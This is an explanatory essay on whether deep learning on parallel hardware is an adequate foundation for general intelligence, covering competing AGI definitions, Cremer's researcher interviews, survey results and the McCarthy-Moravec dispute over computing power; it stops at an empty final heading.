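# Is deep learning on parallel hardware an adequate foundation for general intelligence?

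## What the question asks

Deep learning is the practice of training many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights until they make fewer errors or earn more reward. Optimists hold that this method, scaled up on specialised parallel chips and improved step by step, is enough to reach general intelligence: the ability to learn and perform a wide, open-ended range of cognitive tasks. Pessimists hold that at least one essential idea is missing, and some of them add that the chips have been fast enough for years. (An optimist in this sense may still expect the outcome to be terrible.)

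### How the methods work

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list on. Training means finding good weights, and the standard method is gradient descent.

A very small network might have one weight, *w*, and output *w* × *x*. Suppose it is trained on one example, in which the input *x* = 2 should give 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The gradient, the rate at which the squared error changes as *w* changes, is 2 × *x* × (output − target), or 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising *w* lowers the error, so the update moves *w* a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1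 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Repeating the update moves *w* towards 3, where the error is zero.

Large networks have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the layers. The procedure is the same whether the numbers represent pixels, words or moves in a game, and this generality is a large part of its appeal to optimists.

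Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so processing one example takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. Given 100 examples at once, the layer has to produce 100,000 output numbers, none of which depends on any other. An accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) built to do many simple operations in parallel, computes thousands of these numbers at the same time and can reuse each weight across many examples. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to long sequences of varied instructions, but matrix multiplication needs little of that flexibility. A learning method that did not break down into large matrix products would benefit much less from an accelerator, so whether the hardware is adequate can only be judged for a particular method.

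Parallel chips were only one cause of the current boom. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, points out that deep networks had existed since the 1970s and took off around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward signal instead of being given the right answers. Gradient descent then makes the actions that led to more reward than expected more probable. This lets the system find solutions that no human demonstrated, but learning can take an enormous number of trials because a reward at the end of a long game carries little information about which move earned it.

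A language model is a network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training penalises it for giving the actual next token a low probability. Developers then usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and any new information is held only in its input text.

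### Four readings of "adequate foundation"

People who argue about whether deep learning is an adequate foundation often have different claims in mind. At least four are in circulation:

- (a) Scaling alone suffices: more compute, data and size, with the method left largely as it is.
- (b) Scaling plus incremental changes suffices, where the changes are refinements and recombinations of known techniques.
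- (c) General intelligence needs a new idea, but the idea will live inside deep learning, in networks trained by gradient descent.
- (d) General intelligence needs something outside deep learning, such as explicit symbolic reasoning or a different kind of machine.

By the definitions above, (a) and (b) are optimistic and (c) and (d) are pessimistic. But someone who holds (b) and someone who holds (c) may agree about nearly every experiment and expect mostly the same research to succeed. They disagree about whether the next important technique will count as a new idea, which is partly a matter of taste. For example, training a language model by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers combines two known ingredients, so it looks like (b). But a researcher who said in 2021 that language models lacked reasoning could fairly call the same technique the missing idea.

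In mid-2021, Mitchell described the open debate as whether more layers and more training data could bring understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. That sets (a) against (c) and (d) and leaves out (b), which is roughly the course the leading companies have taken. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Showing that scaling alone has failed is not yet an argument against that programme. The ambiguity also affects interviews, including those with 25 researchers in the next section, because "deep learning is not enough" can deny (a) or assert (d).

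Hardware is a separate axis, and views on it do not follow from views on method. The table gives one holder for each combination.

| | The methods are enough | The methods are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The hardware is enough** | Blaise Agüera y Arcas: language models are already general | Joscha Bach: a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less |
| **The hardware is not enough** | Hans Moravec, of the machines of the 1990s | Roger Penrose: no digital computer can do what human understanding does |

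The top row comes from Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article on the shifting meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI arrived with the first large language models. If he is right, the chips and methods that produced those models were sufficient for it. Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that an intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet and vast computing power. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would have read less. He does not make a claim about chips, but his objection implies that a shortage of them is not the obstacle.

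Moravec, a roboticist, expected programs to improve steadily once machines approached the brain's processing power. His contemporary John McCarthy thought that computers had long been fast enough and that programmers did not know what to tell them. Moravec's cell therefore applies to hardware at a particular time, as must any claim that hardware falls short. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, holds an extreme version of the position in the last cell. He argues that understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, in which case faster chips would not help.

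### Two definitions, two answers

The other source of confusion is the goal. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in response to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which recounts the exchange, faults Huang for never defining the term. It also faults Marcus, who had helped to write a definition, for turning instead to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

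*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which Marcus helped to write, defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which grew out of a century of statistical work on ability tests and divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper specifies tasks for ten of these abilities and gives each ability 10% of the total score, with 100% counting as AGI.

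GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Scores rose in seven of the ten domains. Mathematics went from 4 to the full 10 points, reasoning on unfamiliar problems from 0 to 7, and auditory processing from 0 to 6. Scores did not change for speed (3), retrieval from long-term memory (4) or long-term memory storage (0). In retrieval, neither model earned any of the points for avoiding made-up facts. Long-term memory storage covers abilities such as recalling yesterday's conversation or applying a user's correction a week later.

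Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting abilities equally is only one way to calculate the total score, and that a system could score 90% while being unable to store new memories, a kind of amnesia that would badly impair it. They recommend reporting the whole profile. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, developers put entire codebases into a model's working context because the model cannot remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

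One remedy the paper suggests for the missing memory is an add-on module that keeps adjusting the network's weights as experience comes in. That would fall under reading (b) or at most (c), so none of this makes the paper pessimistic.

A few months later, four scholars at the University of California San Diego reached a different verdict. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that February. They start from an informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the comment among philosophers: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth across domains and real competence within each. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they then remove requirements that no individual person meets, and hold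 that general intelligence does not demand perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like architecture or superhuman ability.

They use three tiers of evidence, in rising order of difficulty. The first is conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best language models pass the first two tiers, and that almost no human passes the third. So, as the lead author Eddy Keming Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

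These two groups could agree on every test result and still give opposite answers, as the example of memory shows. Chen and colleagues dismiss the complaint that language models learn slowly by comparing two chess masters who are now equally good, though one needed ten years to learn and the other needed one. That is a fair reply about sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs. It doesn't address memory, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero, because even the slower master retains what he has learned. François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI puzzles are discussed in a later section, would not accept the chess comparison, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

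Much of the answer depends on how general intelligence is defined. By the San Diego standard, deep learning on accelerators has already been enough, and the four readings are about what has already happened. By the scored standard, it had not been enough as of October 2025, and the disagreement is over whether incremental work can fill the gaps.

Critics have disputed both the *Nature* comment's use of the term AGI and its evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the comment succeeds by redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new environments, and that strong results on known tests do not establish such competence.

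Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter in the same journal, argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He argues that we have a rival explanation for a language model's intelligent behaviour, the known mechanism of statistical token prediction, but none for a person's. He would accept AGI only on evidence that this mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour. This standard seems too strict, because a built machine's mechanism accounts for whatever it does, so no built machine could meet it. Vannacci also conflates the training procedure, which engineers know, with the calculation that the trained weights carry out, which they mostly do not. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, himself stresses this gap in our knowledge of the calculation.

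The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point more carefully on Daily Nous. A vast look-up table could in principle give all the right answers with no intelligence at all, so behaviour cannot define intelligence. Behaviour can be evidence of intelligence, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else we know about whatever produces it.

### The first-step fallacy

If the definition were settled and current systems fell short of it, optimists would point to the rate of improvement. The standard objection, which predates deep learning, is that this argument commits what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, using a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum with intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared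 this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell, who quotes the comparison, finds the same assumption in the reception of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, each of which somebody called a step towards something general.

The history of the field gives the objection some weight. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one built on logic and the other on statistics. The logical school had impressive early results, and by the 1980s it was producing expert systems, programs of hand-written rules that often failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen. Today's language models descend from the statistical school, so anyone who had extrapolated from the early logic programs would have picked the wrong approach.

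But the argument shows only that early success is weak evidence of eventual success. It gives no reason to think that any particular path will fall short. It applies equally to every unfinished research programme, including those that later worked.

Optimists can reply that there is evidence by which to judge whether a method is on the right path, and that the most useful evidence is breadth. Deep Blue got better at chess and at nothing else. If each new generation of a method handles more kinds of task, including kinds that its predecessor could not do at all, then the tree is a poor comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 points in three domains where they gave GPT-4 none. A single high score is weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the organisation's standard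 test software, and 99.9% with software that preserves more of the model's reasoning between steps. Somebody persuaded by Dreyfus can accept both scores and still ask what else the model can now do.

Growing breadth is still imperfect evidence, partly because it depends on who chooses the list of domains. Developers can also raise scores by training on material close to the tests, and Mitchell warns that a benchmark named after "reading comprehension" may reward statistical shortcuts that have little to do with comprehension. A method can also extend to new domains for years and then stall on one ability that it cannot supply. In the 2025 scores, the obvious candidate for such an ability was long-term memory storage, where the newer model scored no higher than its predecessor despite more than doubling its total score.

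## Interviews with 25 researchers, and the limits they named

Long-term memory is only one of the abilities on which deep learning might stall. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked 25 researchers what might limit deep learning, and together they named 40 possible limits. Her paper, *Deep limitations?* (2021), is still a useful guide to the dispute because it gives the reasons on both sides, whereas earlier surveys of experts mostly collected predictions of when general intelligence would arrive.

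Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments rather than a representative sample. She interviewed eight people from machine learning, seven from other parts of computer science, three philosophers, two each from cognitive psychology, mathematics and computational neuroscience, and one engineer. Seven were professors and three were PhD candidates. Most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area.

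The interviewees all judged deep learning against the same goal, which Cremer called high-level machine intelligence and defined as performing like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. No such tests existed, as she points out, so each interviewee was free to decide which abilities mattered. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), by Cremer and Whittlestone, evidently draws on the same interviews and uses nearly the same definition, but a footnote explains it as the ability to do every task better than human workers. That is a much higher bar than matching an average adult, and a researcher could easily be optimistic about reaching the lower bar but pessimistic about the higher one.

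The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. Because she asked for limits, even the optimists named some, so the total of 40 doesn't measure how pessimistic the researchers were. She then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists had both raised in support of opposite conclusions, and found five. Cremer did all the interviewing and coding herself, and she describes the resulting list as subjective and incomplete.

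### Scale and insight

The optimists stressed how much progress had come from adding data and compute. They thought it plausible that researchers had already found all the foundational ideas, and that trial and error could find whatever else is needed, even without a good theory of why deep learning works. One said that "existing techniques would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", but also expected to need some ingenuity. This view matches reading (b) in the previous section, scaling plus incremental changes, with much of the emphasis on scaling.

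The pessimists considered deep learning useful but expected that essential insights were missing. They drew on what they knew of animal intelligence and thought the early successes might have been the easy ones. Some also blamed research habits, such as poor benchmarks and unpublished negative results. One compared the belief in continued progress to a religion. It is often unclear whether these people held reading (c), a new idea within deep learning, or (d), something outside it, and the interviewees did not agree on what deep learning was.

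Each side also thought its own view took better account of uncertainty. One optimist complained about colleagues who gave human-level AI a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose one model of AI progress implies a 50% chance. A forecaster who gives that model a weight of *w* must put the overall chance at 0.5 × *w* or more, so a forecast of 0.1% means that *w* is at most 0.2%, and the forecaster is at least 99.8% sure the model is wrong. This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 50%, and a pessimist can reply that forecasters don't have to give a model weight just because somebody has proposed it.

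The same split appears in *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 blog post on whether human-level AI is a conceptual or an engineering problem. According to the post, finding out whether the brain learns by backpropagation would help to decide. If it does, evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution, but if the brain uses another method and still learns from far fewer examples, a better algorithm probably exists. A commenter objected that the answer could matter less than it seems, because the brain's advantage may lie in the structure it is born with.

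Another commenter recalled asking the alignment researcher Paul Christiano how many non-trivial theoretical insights were still needed. As the commenter remembered it, Christiano said plausibly zero or one, but he also thought that the field had not had one since the 1980s. According to a follow-up comment, 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art within three years. If that is right, decades of progress needed almost no new insight. That is encouraging for optimists, though a pessimist could accept the same history and say that this progress did not address the hard part of the problem.

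### The five disputed questions

Two of Cremer's five questions are about what a trained network has learned. One is whether networks form abstract representations effectively, and the other is whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism.

Optimists were impressed by how well networks performed on test data, and attributed this to the networks finding useful representations without human assumptions about the domain. Pessimists listed forming abstract, disentangled representations among the abilities that deep learning lacks. A disentangled representation keeps the components of a thing separate so that the learner can recombine them. Suppose objects vary in shape, colour and position, with ten possibilities for each. A learner that separates these features has 30 values to learn, whereas one that treats every combination as something new has 1,000. A fourth feature raises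 the totals to 40 and 10,000. Pessimists had this sort of growth in mind when they complained that deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new feature.

Test data usually resemble the training data, so a high test score can hide the statistical shortcuts that Mitchell warns of. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for example, the network may be recognising the grass. An optimist who cites success on new pictures of cows on grass and a pessimist who cites failure on a cow at the beach may both be talking about "generalisation", but they mean different things by it. Cremer suspected that some of the disagreement came from such differences in meaning. Better tests use problems that familiar associations cannot solve, as the ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to do.

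The question about causal models has three parts: whether intelligence needs compressed, explanatory models of cause and effect, whether deep learning can build them, and whether doing so is feasible. An optimist can say yes to all three or deny that such models are necessary. The pessimistic case predates the interviews. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, repeats a complaint he made in *The New Yorker* five years earlier, that these techniques have no way of representing causal relationships such as those between diseases and symptoms.

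The computer scientist Judea Pearl stated this complaint more precisely. *Deep learning deeper flaws*, a 2018 essay on four sceptical arguments, summarises his distinction between three levels of inference: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The difference can be seen in a hypothetical hospital with 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

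- **Association.** Of the 100 treated patients, 40 severe and 18 mild cases recover, which makes 58%. Of the 100 untreated patients, 8 severe and 64 mild cases recover, which makes 72%. Patients who take the drug do worse.
- **Intervention.** If the hospital treated everybody, 90 mild and 50 severe patients would recover, or 70% of the total. If it treated nobody, 80 and 40 would recover, or 60%. Giving the drug helps.
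- **Counterfactuals.** Would a particular patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it? The averages above cannot answer this.

In symbols, the association is P(recovery | drug). The effect of intervening is P(recovery | do(drug)). In this example, it equals the sum of P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity) over both levels of severity. The two differ because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, which makes it a confounder.

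A network trained to predict recovery from treatment alone would learn the 58% and 72% recovery rates. Those rates are correct for that prediction task but would mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe. A million more patient records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without fixing this problem. Recording severity would help, but someone has to know to adjust for it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that scale alone can produce causal understanding. The essay reports Pearl's conclusion that human-level reasoning requires analysis driven by an explicit causal model.

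Cremer also asks whether deep learning will support, and require, learning by intervention, which means acting in a real environment. Deep learning already supports it, since reinforcement learning works this way. Whether it requires it is less clear, because a language model's training text includes many reports of other people's interventions, such as clinical trials. A model can learn from such a report that a drug works without treating anyone, so text can teach it more than the associations found in patient records alone. But this works only where somebody has already done the experiment and described it. In an unfamiliar situation, the system has to decide for itself what to try. GPT-6 Astra's scores on interactive puzzles, where the player has to find out the rules by acting, are therefore more relevant evidence than correct answers about well-known causes. Still, experimenting on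 puzzles is much cheaper and safer than experimenting on hospitals or factories, and the practical obstacle may be a shortage of data from real-world experiments.

It is still unclear whether networks need only a sufficiently complex environment to develop long-term, hierarchical planning. Optimists thought planning might emerge with scale, while pessimists rarely believed that more data and compute would produce new skills. Cremer proposed developing tests of whether a reinforcement learning agent has learned to plan or has only picked up rules of thumb.

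*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* describes such a test. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was a general-purpose network with no explicit model of how its moves would change the board. The researchers first used probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a network's internal activity, to look for concepts relevant to planning, and then examined how the network formed plans. When they altered the plans directly, the agent's behavior changed. The plans emerged during training together with the ability to play better when given extra computation.

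The last step matters most, because a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. The result is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without being designed to, which many pessimists doubted. But Sokoban has a small board and fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks can also learn to plan projects that take months. The growing length of the tasks that language models complete is more relevant to that question.

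### Which limits have fallen

One of the 40 limitations was grammar, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as constructing and decomposing sentences according to correct grammatical rules. Language models have overcome it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) disclose that three language models did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their report for the research organisation RAND, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Drafting a report takes more than grammar, and is closer to writing the discussion sections that Cremer had asked about.

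Causal reasoning was another of the 40 limits, and researchers still argue about it. The hospital example suggests why grammar and causal reasoning fared so differently. Every well-formed sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, and a model that breaks the rules predicts the next word badly, so ordinary training directly improves its grammar. But the same data often fits more than one causal structure. Causal reasoning is also harder to test, because a model that correctly says a drug works may have worked this out or may have read it, and its answer would be the same.

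The limitations were not independent, so it is risky to count how many have been overcome. Cremer and Whittlestone drew a graph of which abilities they thought depended on which, in order to find "canaries", abilities whose arrival would unlock many others. They did this without a panel of experts and call the results preliminary, but later progress fits the general idea. Language models improved at grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning, which are separate entries in their table. Continual learning, also in the table, has proved much harder to achieve, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage shows.

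### The objection that the interviews are out of date

Soon after the paper appeared, Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued for the importance of scaling, pointed out that the interviews predated OpenAI's 2020 large language model, GPT-3, and its image models CLIP and DALL-E. He found some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete", including one from an optimist who expected progress to come from a type of network that was already losing popularity. He credited the same optimist with predicting that training on code from GitHub would be useful. He assumed that the pessimists would now say the same things more loudly and angrily.

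Cremer replied that her interviewees had been neither loud nor angry. She had meant the paper to make readers engage with the opposing position. No one had based their position on just a few papers, she wrote, so a year of progress would not clearly favor one side. Views that could not yet be falsified had influenced both camps.

Branwen was right about several of the particular claims. One pessimist had said that deep learning works well with large amounts of labelled data and fairly well-defined tasks. Marcus likewise reported in 2018 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation, had become "deeply suspicious" of it because it depended on labelled data. Language models then used backpropagation to learn from ordinary text, in which the next word serves as the label. They overcame a supposedly fundamental limit without a new kind of learning algorithm, which favours reading (b).

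Cremer was right that the underlying questions would survive. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) takes up her five questions under the heading of whether deep learning is enough, well after GPT-3 and its successors appeared. But her reply gives little support to either optimists or pessimists about deep learning. If a view could not be tested in 2020, its survival in 2021 was no evidence for it, and people who hold such views ought to say in advance what would change their minds. Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

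More recent interviews come closer to this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports which milestones or evidence would considerably change researchers' views. The topic appears in 22 transcripts, and the most common type of answer, given eight times, concerned coding. One participant would be impressed by 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another by a tenfold boost to the productivity of AI researchers. These milestones are much easier to check than "concept formation" or "common sense" from the earlier list. They are also further from Cremer's question, because a system could reach all of them and people could still disagree about whether it had needed a new idea.

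Better evidence, such as another benchmark result, may not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues separate the dispute over scaling, architecture and the limits of current approaches from disputes over how fast capability will grow and how fast it will spread through society. They find that differing definitions of AGI explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains when definitions and information are held constant. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This supports Cremer's view that the camps differ in their background assumptions.

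### What a poll can add

Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common each view is. The most quoted figure on this comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which received 475 responses from its community (AAAI, 2025). The survey accompanied a study by 24 senior researchers. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

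About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. AAAI reports how many people responded but not how many were invited, so we can't tell how much the volunteers differed from everyone else. Respondents could also skip topics, and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered those on AGI, the 76% represents about 200 people. Academics mostly lack the compute for large-scale training, which may incline them to doubt that it is the answer, and employees of companies with that compute may have the opposite bias.

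The question's wording matters more than the sample. Taken literally, the question is about reading (a), scaling alone, so an optimist who holds (b) could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Landymore's "dead end" is a stronger claim, because spending on scaling may be necessary even if it is not sufficient.

Other answers in the survey give mixed evidence about what respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered the question, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which seems closer to (d). But 77% rated new neural network architectures as important or very important for making AI trustworthy, which is closer to (c). The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. When a language model writes and runs a program to check a calculation, some people will see a neural network using a tool, while others will see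 reasoning that is mainly symbolic.

The panel's list of shortcomings overlaps heavily with Cremer's. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The survey shows that in early 2025 the wider research community had no consensus that scaling alone would be enough, and that experienced researchers still took the old objections seriously, though it cannot show that those objections were correct.

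Past expert forecasts give some reason for caution. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the 1,634 people they approached, 352 replied (about 21%), and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. According to Sarma and colleagues, the corresponding date moved 13 years earlier between the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, which puts the 2022 figure at 2060. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so none of these dates deserves much weight by itself. The pattern is more informative, because the median moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023. These researchers were reacting to progress that most of them had not foreseen, and the AAAI poll surveyed a similar community at one point in the same process.

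## The dispute over whether hardware is already sufficient

The researchers in these interviews and surveys argued mostly about methods. An older argument is about whether computers are, or have long been, fast enough for general intelligence. It began at Stanford in the 1970s between John McCarthy, a founder of AI, and his student Hans Moravec, who was trying to make robots see.

### McCarthy against Moravec

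In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) held that computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, "if only we knew how to program them". The PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories of the 1970s, executed just under one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In McCarthy's view, whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand the mental mechanism the task requires. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting calculation for understanding. Go programs were still very bad, which he also attributed to this lack of understanding. He saw no advantage in parallel machines apart from their speed.

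A single processor can do anything a parallel machine can do, only more slowly. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, thought the slowness mattered enormously. He estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than the computers of the day, and he called this gap a "major distorting influence" on AI research. He compared the problem to flight. An aeroplane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but with a strong enough engine even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wing later by experiment. In his view, AI researchers had such slow computers that they spent their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist. With more power, they could have tried several inefficient methods and refined the best one.

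McCarthy (1976) answered within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this "simply false". As a test, he proposed that if machine vision lacked only speed, somebody should be able to demonstrate it in slow motion. By his reading of Moravec's figures, an existing computer could fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds (a little under two days), and a newer model could do it in 32,000 seconds (about nine hours).

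This argument works well against anyone who claims to have a finished program that merely runs too slowly, but it is weaker against a method that has to learn. At nine hours per picture, a single pass through a million training pictures would take about 1,000 years, and the researcher would then want to adjust the method and repeat the process. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

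In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that the idea that the computers of his day were sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. Language models have since made the idea look doubtful for reasoning too, at least with any known method.

### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec's best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina because biologists understand what this nervous tissue does and robot-vision programs do something similar.

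1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image, about ten times per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

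Most of the uncertainty is in the third step, which assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth of this figure. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts he gives in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a ratio of only 1,000 and an answer of 10^12.

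Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check only rules out estimates that are wildly wrong.

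Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected a machine costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS during the 2020s. He attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more research groups had to share them. Methods changed when the available power rose. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples once they had more than 100 MIPS.

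Optimists still make this argument, which anticipates the "bitter lesson" discussed in the section on language models. In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) argues that the half-century since 1976 has vindicated Moravec. Albanie had spent months designing specialised networks for computer vision when, in early 2021, a simple system with far more training compute outperformed them. His experience shows that more compute can beat specialised design, but the simple system also needed a learning method that could use that compute.

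Moravec's record as a forecaster is mixed. By his 2004 account, he first put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale project could build a machine that fast in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he had extended this to twenty years. He then raised the estimate to 10^13 and later to 10^14, and moved the date to about 2030. His later forecasts have done well. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls the 1988 version "remarkably accurate", and a high-end gaming card now performs close to 10^14 operations per second.

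Moravec's forecast about the price of arithmetic has come true. But a gaming card with the right number of operations doesn't match a person, so the number of operations was not enough, as McCarthy had said. Moravec had allowed for some delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

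### What Russell thought was missing

Faster hardware does not help if the program is wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that new ideas matter more, and called it overly optimistic to suggest that AI simply needed more data or computing power. Language systems were already processing thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has read, yet their understanding was still brittle and "often parrot-like". He said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs in language understanding, in making decisions over long timescales and in the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. He also expected the field to return within a decade to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw perception, though he noted that many colleagues disagreed.

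The first item on Russell's list of "conceptual breakthroughs", understanding language, turned out to need little that was conceptually new. Soon after he made the list, language models became far better at understanding text through larger networks and further training, without the swing to logic. The last item, using knowledge cumulatively, was still missing three years later. It requires a system to keep what it learns, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for long-term memory storage in 2025. A list of this kind is therefore better evidence of what current systems lack than of what it will take to supply it.

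### How much computing a brain does

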